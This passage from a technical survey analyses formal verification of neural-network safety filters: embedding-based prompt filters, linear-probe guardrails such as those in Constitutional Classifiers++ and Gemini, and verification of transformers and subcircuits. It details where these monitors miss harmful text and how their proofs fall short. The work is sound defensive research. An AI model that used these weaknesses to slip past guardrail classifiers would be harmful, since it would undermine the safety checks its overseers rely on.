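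In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) conclude that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not of the network as deployed. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Calculating the proof with more digits doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

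The same problem affects rules and regions extracted from ReLU networks. For an ordinary network, a safety margin may be enough. The auditor calculates the largest possible rounding error, whatever the order of the additions, and requires the score to exceed the threshold by more than that. The two-input filter from the first section has a score of at least 1.1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.9, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are millions of times smaller. A network designed to exploit rounding would need very large intermediate values or many steps that amplify errors, so its error bound would be too large for the proof to succeed.

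Researchers are also trying to verify the deployed calculation directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general software verifiers to the network's code, although these scale poorly to large networks. Its example is SoftSign, a smooth function used in some units, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead uses limits on how fast a network's output can change.

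Verifiers can also give false proofs because of ordinary programming errors, which the hidden violations in the verification competition are meant to expose. The competition uses a version of *SoundnessBench* (2024), which has 26 networks with 206 planted violations. The networks were trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct ones almost everywhere nearby, so that a quick search wouldn't find the violations.

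Truth-table filters allow a much simpler check. Each filter has at most 512 possible inputs, so an auditor can run all of them on the machine that will be used in service and compare the outputs with the extracted table. If the machine always gives the same output for the same input, this check detects both rounding errors and mistakes in the extraction program, even though the filter's weights are real numbers.

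## Prompt filters built on sentence embeddings

The verification competition's safeNLP benchmark includes two trained filters similar to the invented two-input filter in earlier sections. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. In both, a language model turns the sentence into an embedding, and a small ReLU network classifies it. Verifiers can determine in seconds whether these networks meet a specification, but interpreting the results for actual sentences is much harder.

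### The two filters

The first filter uses R-U-A-Robot, a data set of 6,800 sentences such as "Am I speaking with a person?" and similar sentences that ask about something else. European Union legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, so a filter that misses the question could cause a developer to break the law. The second filter uses medical questions that experts had sorted by risk. The higher-risk groups were so small that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, merged all the levels. The filter therefore detects medical questions but doesn't distinguish between levels of risk.

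*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that prepares such filters for verification. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into 384 numbers, which principal component analysis compresses to 30 while preserving as much of the variation between sentences as possible. The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, one for each class, for a total of 4,226 weights and biases. With ordinary training, a network of this size classified about 94% of test sentences correctly on both data sets.

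Verification covers only the classifier, the last network in the filter. The base version of BERT, the model behind Sentence-BERT, has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier in 2023 could handle a few hundred thousand units. If Sentence-BERT gives a sentence a misleading embedding, proofs about the classifier will not reveal the error.

### Drawing a box around a sentence

ANTONIO uses example sentences to construct a specification for the classifier's numerical inputs:

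1. Take a sentence that the filter should recognize, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generate rewordings. Some have typing errors, others have a missing or repeated word, and language models can rephrase the whole sentence.
2. Embed the sentence and its rewordings, and reduce each embedding to 30 numbers. Rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most, so that the boxes fit more tightly.
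3. Find the smallest and largest value of each of the 30 numbers. These ranges define a box.
4. Use a verifier to check whether the network gives the right class at every point in the box.

Darrah and colleagues also used minimum and maximum values to set the conditions of their flight rules. Their boxes were meant to describe the network, whereas ANTONIO's specify what it should do.

A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit more closely than a box, but computing one in 30 dimensions takes too long. ANTONIO can also draw a fixed-size cube around each sentence's embedding without using rewordings.

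### Rules for the whole filter and for one box

The formula for one hidden layer gives the maximum number of regions for 128 units and 30 inputs:

C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 30) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁹.

That is less than a billionth of the 2¹²⁸ possible with all 384 inputs, but listing the regions at a billion per second would still take about seven trillion years. The actual number over the whole input space is probably close to the maximum, because networks with one hidden layer usually reach it.

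Inside one box, only the undecided units matter, meaning those that can be either on or off there. An auditor can find them exactly by computing each unit's smallest and largest possible weighted sums, setting every input to whichever end of its range gives the sum in question. If both sums have the same sign, the unit is fixed. This takes only a few thousand multiplications per box.

Listing the regions is practical with up to about 20 undecided units, but a rough calculation for R-U-A-Robot suggests that a typical box has many more than that. The boxes that Casadio and colleagues drew around sentences and their word-level rewordings have an average volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, equal to that of a 30-dimensional cube with sides of about 0.1. The box around all the training sentences has sides averaging about 0.72, so the small boxes are roughly a seventh as wide.

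Suppose each of a unit's 30 weights is 1 or −1. Each input can move by 0.05 from the center of the small cube, so the weighted sum can change by up to 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 in either direction. If the sentences were spread evenly over the large box and the unit's boundary ran through the middle, the weighted sum would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 across sentences, so the unit would be undecided in about 80% of the small cubes. By this estimate, a typical box has about 100 undecided units and could contain up to 5 × 10²⁵ regions.

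Real weights and boxes are less regular than this, so the estimate could be far off. But results from two verifiers also suggest that undecided units are common. ERAN replaces undecided units with approximate bounds, while Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, is complete. Casadio and colleagues report that, on the word-level boxes and a network with ordinary training, ERAN proved 1.80% of the specifications and Marabou 11.69%. If every unit were fixed in a box, the network would be linear there and ERAN would have nothing to approximate, so most of the boxes Marabou proved must contain undecided units.

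Extraction becomes realistic in much smaller boxes. In a cube with sides of 0.01, the same calculation gives about 13 undecided units and at most 8,192 regions, which a program could list quickly. But cubes this small contain hardly any rewordings, as the measurements below show.

### What the verifiers settled

Each safeNLP instance pairs one of the two networks with one box and requires the network to classify every point in the box as positive. The organizers selected 1,080 instances at random, with a time limit of 20 seconds each. The results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and, for 2026, from Ladner and colleagues. The last two columns count incorrect or unsupported answers.

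| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Incorrect, 2025 | Incorrect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 418 | 662 | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 387 | 660 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 390 | 573 | 0 | 86 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 262 | 579 | 0 | 54 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 258 | 639 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 254 | 645 | 0 | 0 |
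| Bright | – | – | 278 | 659 | – | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 161 | 662 | – | 0 |
| N2v | – | – | 161 | 644 | – | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 139 | 585 | – | 0 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 0 | 203 | 21 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | 162 | 0 | – | 661 |

α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 benchmark instances in both years, and Vibecheck did the same in 2026. The totals differ between the years, probably because the organizers drew a new random sample.

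About 60% of the specifications were false, even though the developers had trained both networks to resist changes within such boxes. The violations are also easy to find. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, refuted all 662 false specifications in 2026. It proved only 161 of the 418 true ones, so the more advanced methods make a difference in proofs.

SobolBox's 795 proofs in 2025 can't all be right, since α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080 boxes. In their main results, the organizers counted a violation only if it reappeared exactly when they reran the network. When they allowed an error of one millionth to compensate for rounding differences between machines, SobolBox's incorrect answers across the main benchmarks rose from 55 to 437. Some of the violations must therefore be extremely close to the border between the two classes.

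Most of the incorrect answers that NeuralSAT (86 of 94) and nnenum (54 of 58) gave in 2026 were also on the safeNLP benchmark. Neither tool had an incorrect answer on safeNLP in 2025, so the stricter check on violations in 2026 may be the reason.

### Points without sentences

A violation in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding, whereas a violation in ACAS Xu describes an encounter that could happen, at least in principle. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. It affects text more than images because any grid of pixel values is an image, while sentences map to separate points in the embedding space with empty space between them.

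A box makes the problem worse. A sentence and six rewordings give seven points, which lie in a flat slice of at most six dimensions. The box around them usually extends in all 30 dimensions, so it has more than a billion corners. The network can fail at one of those corners even if it classifies every possible rewording correctly.

An auditor can't check this by turning the point back into text, because the embedding has no inverse. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle for boxes in a language model's hidden state, which the next section covers.

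The gap can also make a successful proof misleading. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The reworded question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring how often boxes contain sentences with the wrong meaning and reporting this along with the share of boxes verified.

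### How many rewordings the boxes catch

Casadio and colleagues measured how much text the boxes cover by generating 144,500 new rewordings of the R-U-A-Robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, then counting how many fell inside at least one box. The table compares this coverage with the share of boxes that ERAN could verify for networks with ordinary training.

| Data set | Type of box | Boxes verified by ERAN | Rewordings inside a box |
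|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes around word-level rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| R-U-A-Robot | One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% |
| Medical | Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Boxes around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |
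| Medical | One large box | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the medical data, they caught only ten of the 11,209 rewordings. The boxes around rewordings do better on both measures than cubes of similar volume, at least for R-U-A-Robot. (On the medical data, the boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes and catch almost the same share.)

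Casadio and colleagues find the 47.67% encouraging because the boxes together take up only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around all the training sentences. That larger box catches only three percentage points more.

But the figure includes boxes that failed verification. Marabou verified 11.69% of the word-level boxes. If those boxes contained an average share of the rewordings, only about 6% of rewordings would be in a verified box. The true share could be lower, because smaller boxes tend to be easier to verify and to contain fewer rewordings.

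The test is also fairly easy, because the new rewordings were made from the same sentences as the boxes, with similar edits. A real user might phrase the question unlike any of the training sentences. Even so, more than half of the rewordings fell outside every box, where the proofs don't apply.

### What robust training changes

ANTONIO can train a network to withstand changes within the boxes. It starts at a training sentence's embedding and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. If a step leaves the box, ANTONIO moves the point back to the edge. The network then learns to classify the resulting point correctly. Each dimension of the embedding has its own step size because a box can be much wider in some dimensions than in others.

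Casadio and colleagues published these results for R-U-A-Robot in 2023. Each figure is the share of boxes that Marabou verified.

| Training | Cubes with sides of 0.1 | Boxes around character-level rewordings | Boxes around word-level rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79% | 4.88% | 11.69% |
| Robust on cubes | 18.46% | 21.99% | 41.93% |
| Robust on character-level boxes | 7.37% | 30.41% | 41.93% |
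| Robust on word-level boxes | 12.17% | 25.82% | 45.12% |

Robust training raised the share of word-level boxes that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12%. Sentence-BERT stays the same, so the boxes don't move and still contain 47.67% of the rewordings. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of rewordings in a verified box would rise from about 6% to 22%.

The 2024 paper attributes the success of robust training mainly to the information about meaning in the boxes. The 2023 figures support this only weakly for word-level boxes, where training on plain cubes gave 41.93%, three points less than training on the boxes. The advantage was larger for character-level boxes, at 30.41% compared with 21.99%.

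### What rules would add

ANTONIO passes its boxes to verifiers and does not extract rules. Exact rules would add little for this filter. They would list every region of a box where the network fails. For a collision avoidance network, the size of those regions is useful because every point is a possible encounter. For a text filter, a failure region could fill a third of the box and contain no sentences, while a tiny one could contain the most common way of asking the question.

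An auditor can find out which collected sentences fail by running the filter on them. Once the sentences are embedded, classifying all 144,500 rewordings takes about 600 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Rules would be useful only for sentences that nobody has collected, and neither the rules nor a verifier can identify those.

The rules would also be unreadable. Before pruning, a region has 128 conditions with 31 numbers each, and its formula adds 31 more. Describing one region therefore takes 3,999 numbers, almost as many as the 4,226 in the whole network. Each condition combines 30 inputs, and each input is itself a mixture of 384 numbers with no obvious meaning. A reviewer could not tell from such a rule which questions the filter misses.

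A surrogate could instead use rules about words, such as "if the message contains 'robot' and 'you', treat it as a question about identity". These rules would be readable but, like any surrogate's, could disagree with the filter, most likely on unusual phrasings. Exact rules about words would require converting Sentence-BERT as well, which is far too large to convert.

Exact analysis is more useful when a developer simplifies the filter, for example by removing units that seem redundant. The network has only one hidden layer, so the fast equivalence test from Stargalla and colleagues applies. Without listing any regions, it can check whether the old and new versions give the same score for every possible embedding. If they do, every sentence also keeps its score, but if they differ, the test doesn't show whether any sentence is affected.

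## Guardrail classifiers built on a language model's internal state

A guardrail classifier can read the internal state of a language model directly instead of using a separate embedding program. As the model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Some classifiers only compute a weighted sum of these numbers and compare it with a threshold. This last step is already an exact rule with a single condition, so no extraction is needed. Kezins and colleagues used this in May 2026 to check three classifiers for toxic text. Every set of boxes they drew around harmful texts contained points that the classifier would let through.

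### The worst point of a box

The researchers trained the classifiers themselves, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each one, the language model condenses a text into the hidden state x of a single token. The last layer multiplies x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Since σ(z) always rises with z, this is the same as

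w·x + b > ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

This inequality reproduces the last layer exactly. No units switch on or off, so the whole hidden space is one linear region. For Llama, τ is 0.80 and the right-hand side is about 1.39.

The specification requires the classifier to flag every point in a box around the hidden states of harmful texts, an approach that comes from ANTONIO. Suppose coordinate i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. As in the search for undecided units in the previous section, the auditor sets each coordinate to the end of its range that makes the sum smallest, which is lᵢ for a positive weight and uᵢ for a negative one. The lowest weighted sum in the box is therefore

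Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If this minimum exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the classifier flags every point in the box and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise the answer is SAT, and the point where the minimum occurs is a counterexample.

For example, suppose that the hidden state has three coordinates, the weighted sum is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.2, and the classifier flags a text when this is positive. Three harmful texts define the box:

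| Point | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Text B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Text C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Worst point of the box | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The classifier flags all three texts, but the answer is SAT because other points in the box fail. These points make up only about 0.13% of the box. The worst one combines the first two coordinates of text B with the third coordinate of text C, and there may be no text with that hidden state.

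### What the boxes contained

Kezins and colleagues built their boxes from 10,000 harmful texts in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hateful and harmless statements. They first rotated the axes, as ANTONIO does. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged. They drew a single box for each classifier, and also grouped the texts into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

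The best threshold balances missed harmful texts against false alarms on 100 harmful and 100 harmless evaluation texts. The cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts. The AUC measures how reliably a classifier scores harmful texts above harmless ones.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9560 | 0.8229 | 0.9937 |
| Best threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
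| Cautious threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful evaluation texts flagged at the best threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Single box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Clustered boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Estimated coverage, best threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Estimated coverage, cautious threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

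The researchers built the boxes from 9,900 texts and tested how well they captured another 100 harmful texts. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new texts, but Llama's contained only 23%. Llama is nevertheless the most accurate of the three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues conclude that it spreads harmful texts over a very large region.

The number of coordinates could explain much of this difference. Along any one axis, a new text has only a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 similar texts, but to be inside the box it has to stay within the range along every axis. If the axes were independent, the chance of that would be about 86% with 768 coordinates, as in the standard small version of GPT-2, and about 44% with Llama's 4,096. The axes also fit the texts that define the box better than they fit new ones, which lowers the share further. Kezins and colleagues list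 the large number of dimensions as a limitation. Clustering barely helped, raising the share for Llama to 28% at most.

GPT-2's box has the opposite problem. Its precision was 56%, which by the usual definition means that about 65 of the 100 harmless test texts were inside it (44 by the paper's wording of the definition). A good classifier should give those texts low scores, so checking a box like this should return SAT.

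### What SAT adds to an ordinary test

Kezins and colleagues couldn't turn a worst point back into text, so they looked for real errors among the texts they had used to build the boxes. Some of these known harmful texts scored far below both thresholds, and the researchers took this as confirmation.

The errors are real, but they make the SAT answers for the single boxes redundant. A single box contains every text used to build it, so its lowest score can't be higher than the lowest score among those texts. In Llama's box, a text score of 0.003 guarantees SAT at a threshold of 0.80 without calculating the worst point. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same errors and which texts caused them.

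Replacing the box with the texts' convex hull would not change this, because a weighted sum over a convex hull is lowest at one of the original points. For a linear last layer, proving that the whole hull is safe is therefore the same as testing each text. Using a box adds only the part of the box outside the hull, which may contain no texts.

It is unclear whether the same argument applies to the clustered boxes. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, can leave out texts that don't fit any dense group. If it left out the texts with low scores, the SAT answers came from empty corners, as in the three-coordinate example. The paper gives one verdict for each set of clusters and no scores for individual clusters, so it doesn't show how many boxes failed or whether any of them contained a missed text. Listing the lowest text score in each cluster next to the lowest score in its box would settle this.

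An UNSAT answer would be more valuable because it would cover every future text whose hidden state falls inside the box. For Llama, however, it would cover only about a quarter of new harmful texts like those in ToxiGen. It also would not cover other kinds of harm, such as help with weapons or violations of privacy, which Kezins and colleagues list as another limitation.

### Coverage under a fitted curve

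The coverage figures come from a different method. Instead of a box, Kezins and colleagues fitted one or more multidimensional bell curves (normal distributions) to the harmful hidden states. A weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates is itself normal, with some mean m and standard deviation s. The share of the curve that the classifier would flag is therefore

1 − Φ((t − m)/s),

where t is ln(τ/(1 − τ)) and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With several curves, the result is a weighted average.

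This calculation is exact, but it gives a probability under the fitted model, not a measured share of harmful texts. For BERT, the researchers used a single bell curve that includes all the correlations between coordinates. The mean and variance of its weighted sum are essentially those of the 10,000 texts' own weighted sums, so the model in effect fits a bell curve to 10,000 known numbers. The researchers could have counted directly how many of those numbers exceed the threshold, but the paper doesn't report that count.

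The curves also don't match the results on the evaluation texts. BERT flagged 86% of the harmful ones, but its estimated coverage is 55%. For Llama the figures are 100% and 80%. If a fifth of harmful texts scored below 0.80, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones would all score 0.80 or more is about 2 in 10 billion. Either the evaluation texts are unlike the other 10,000, or the curve is wrong. The curve could plausibly be wrong, because Llama has too many coordinates for the researchers to estimate all the correlations between them. The researchers ignored the correlations instead, and they warn that this may understate how widely the harmful texts vary.

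BERT's coverage rises from 55% at the best threshold to 100% at the cautious threshold of 0.13 because its curve is centered close to the best threshold. The 100% is rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 texts scored 0.070, which is below the cautious threshold.

### Exact rules for probes

The exact rule for Llama's last layer has 4,096 coefficients, and the coordinates they apply to have no names. A lender can check whether a higher credit score lowers the predicted risk, but a reviewer has no similar expectation about coordinate 2,017 of a hidden state. The individual coefficients also have no fixed meaning. Kezins and colleagues replaced all of them by rotating the axes, and no decision changed. A reviewer would want to know which texts produce a high weighted sum, but that depends on the roughly eight billion parameters of the underlying language model. The researchers state that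 their method gives no guarantee about that model.

These classifiers are also called probes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to measure how well a flat boundary separates categories at each layer of a network. Companies now use them as guardrails because the language model has already computed the hidden states, so running a probe takes little extra computation.

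*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which combines a linear probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe computes a score from all the layers at every token and keeps a running average. If the average exceeds a threshold, the classifier examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

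The probe at one token is a single inequality. It has 188,416 coefficients in the example Cunningham and colleagues use, a model with 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates each. The running average is still linear, so the exact rule for a 500-token response is 500 inequalities joined by "or". This rule describes only when the system consults the second classifier, which is itself a transformer.

Google's probes are not all linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several designs for detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and say that their findings informed the probes Google deployed. The designs differ in how far exact extraction can go:

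| Probe | How it reaches a score | Exact rule for a prompt of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Averages a weighted sum over all tokens | One inequality |
| ReLU | Passes each token through ReLU layers, then averages | Linear regions, possibly very many |
| MultiMax | Applies ReLU layers, then adds up the highest token score from each of several heads (parallel scoring units) | Linear regions, with up to 10³⁰ combinations of winning tokens for ten heads and 1,000 tokens |
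| Attention | Weights the tokens using exponentials | No finite list of linear formulas |

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main comparison uses attention weights, so exact extraction doesn't apply to it. Their combined system also includes a language model, which determines the classification only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

### Why the transformer itself is out of reach

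BERT, GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, networks in which attention layers let each token take in information from others. An attention head, one of several parallel units in such a layer, works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results gives that token's score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of all the exponentials.
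3. The head uses these weights to average further numbers, the values, computed from the tokens.

Region extraction fails because no finite list of linear formulas can reproduce softmax, whose exponential is curved everywhere. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, therefore count regions for a simplified transformer in which each head attends only to the token with the highest score. With N tokens, L layers, H heads per layer and d coordinates per token, the maximum number of regions grows as N to the power of L × min(H, d − 1). For a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and a 1,000-token prompt, this is about 10⁴³². A trained model might have far fewer, but even a transformer redesigned for extraction could have too many regions to list.

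Verifiers can work with bounds instead of regions. For attention, the main difficulty is bounding the product of query and key. If an entry q of the query and an entry k of the key both lie between 0 and 1, then q and k are each a simple upper bound on their product. When both are 0.5, each bound is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. A score in GPT-2 adds up 64 such products, and the looseness carries into every later layer. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which presents the first verification algorithm for transformers with attention, notes that verification is also difficult because the output at each position depends on the inputs at all positions.

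More recent methods choose the bounds more carefully. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two bounds on each product and adjust the blend to suit the specification. On six-layer transformers, they proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. Verification averaged 16 minutes per task on one data set, even though each task changed the embedding of only one word and the networks used a simplified form of normalization. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and far more coordinates. The method is also incomplete, so a failed proof doesn't show that the transformer makes an error. Ladner and colleagues list transformers among the architectures α,β-CROWN can handle, but its bounds for such deep models would probably be too loose to prove much.

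*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding the worst case of softmax only requires sorting if the scores vary independently within known ranges and the values are fixed. It also shows that the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query and a key can both vary within boxes. This doesn't rule out useful tools, since ReLU verification is also NP-hard and useful tools exist for it.

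Ataei also finds that the exact worst case is fast to compute when the query is fixed, or when each token comes from a list of candidates, such as synonyms. The second case suits language well because every combination it considers corresponds to actual words. But these results cover a single attention head. After the first layer, the numbers at each position also depend on the words chosen at other positions, so a short list of candidates per token is no longer enough.

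### Bounds on the probability of a bad response

The program BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) runs the transformer on actual text, which avoids the problem of analyzing attention. It takes one prompt and calculates bounds on the probability that the model's response will satisfy a requirement. A separate checker determines whether a complete response is acceptable.

Suppose a response must not contain a private email address. The model's first token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1.

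1. At the start, the probability of an acceptable response could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. BEAVER explores A, the likeliest beginning. The model stops there with probability 0.9, so the response "A" has a probability of 0.63. The checker accepts it, which raises the lower bound to 0.63.
3. BEAVER explores B. The model stops there with probability 0.75, so the response "B" has a probability of 0.15. The checker rejects it, which lowers the upper bound to 0.85.

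If the auditor requires an acceptable response at least 90% of the time, this prompt already fails, although responses with a total probability of 0.22 remain unexplored. The auditor can stop at any point and the bounds will still be valid. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that exploring the most likely beginning first resolves all responses above a chosen probability with the fewest possible runs of the model.

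The tests covered five models, with 300 prompts per task, many of them containing instructions designed to elicit harmful output. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%, safe if that probability is provably at least 90%, and open if the bounds prove neither.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
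| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as random sampling of responses did, partly because random sampling often repeats responses.

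These guarantees apply to real prompts and responses, so the gap between embeddings and text doesn't arise. But each guarantee covers only one prompt, and the responses in these two tasks were at most 32 tokens long. Longer responses would require many more runs of the model. The auditor also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

The guarantees also depend on the checker. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues used Detoxify, another trained classifier, and counted a response as toxic if its score reached 0.5. When BEAVER proves a prompt safe, it therefore proves only that responses would rarely reach that score, and they could still contain kinds of toxic text that Detoxify misses.

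## Subcircuits of larger models

Extracting exact rules from a whole transformer is infeasible, but an auditor may care about only one of its functions, such as recognizing a request for weapons instructions. If a small group of units performs that function, exact rules for the group might be enough. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, call such a group a circuit.

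Analyzing a subcircuit instead of a whole model could greatly reduce the number of linear regions to examine. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes these regions, rather than neurons or directions, as the basic units for interpreting a network, and predicts that their boundaries reflect boundaries in meaning. Nobody could examine a language model's regions one at a time. By the formula for one hidden layer, a ReLU layer with the dimensions of one in GPT-2 small (768 inputs and 3,072 units) could have more than 10⁷⁴⁸ regions, while a subcircuit of 20 ReLUs with three inputs has at most 1,351. GPT-2's own units use a smooth activation function, so they have no exact linear regions.

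### Finding a subcircuit by elimination

A common way to find a subcircuit is to start with the full network and try removing one component at a time. The researcher patches a component, which means replacing its output with a fixed value such as zero or its average, and runs the network on sample inputs. If the network's output barely changes, the component stays patched. The components left unpatched form the subcircuit, which is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behavior while everything else is patched.

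A few samples can make the wrong subcircuit look faithful. Suppose a tester sets h₂ to zero in the two-input filter and tries (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9). The score doesn't change, because x₁ is below x₂ each time and h₂ is already zero. The tester concludes that h₁ alone determines the score. But at (1, 0.4), h₁ alone gives a score of 0.3 and blocks the prompt, while the full filter gives −0.3 and lets it through. Rules extracted from h₁ would describe that subcircuit exactly but would be wrong about the full filter.

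### Subcircuits with a proof of agreement

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, check subcircuits with a verifier instead of sample inputs. Their first guarantee is that, with the patched values fixed, the subcircuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a continuous set. For example, h₁ alone agrees exactly with the filter at (0.5, 0.55). If each input can change by up to 0.05, x₁ can exceed x₂ by at most 0.05, so h₂ is at most 0.05 and the two scores differ by at most 0.05.

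A verifier normally analyzes one network, so the researchers join the full network and the candidate subcircuit into a single network with shared inputs. They then use α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. They go through the components from the last layers to the first and remove each one whose removal the verifier can prove harmless.

The experiments used four small vision networks: one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs, one for everyday objects, and TaxiNet, which processes runway images for a taxiing aircraft. The components are single neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. The sampling method uses the same search but checks only the sample images. Both methods use zero as the patched value.

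| Network | Components | Average size, sampling | Sampled subcircuits within tolerance | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

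Sampling took less than a third of a second on average, but most of the subcircuits it found went outside the tolerance somewhere near the sample images, not counting the 1% to 5% of cases where the check ran out of time. The proved subcircuits always stay within the tolerance near those images and are only slightly larger.

### How much the proofs cover

Each set of inputs contains three images of the same class and all small variations of them. In the digit network, each pixel can change by up to 0.01. Choosing three other images can produce a different subcircuit, so none of these subcircuits can be called the part of the network that recognizes a 7.

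With wider boxes, the subcircuit grows to include most of the network. When each pixel in the digit images can change by up to 0.05, the average subcircuit has 28.8 of the 34 neurons and takes 28 minutes to find. For TaxiNet, with changes of up to 0.01, the average is 7.9 of the 8 filters. If an auditor wanted the subcircuit to agree with the network on all realistic inputs, the subcircuit might have to be the whole network.

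The tolerance is also loose. For digits, the score of the correct class may differ by up to 2 points, and the scores of the other classes may differ by any amount, so the subcircuit and the network can predict different digits. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which keeps all ten scores within 4 points, and the subcircuits then had 28.1 neurons on average.

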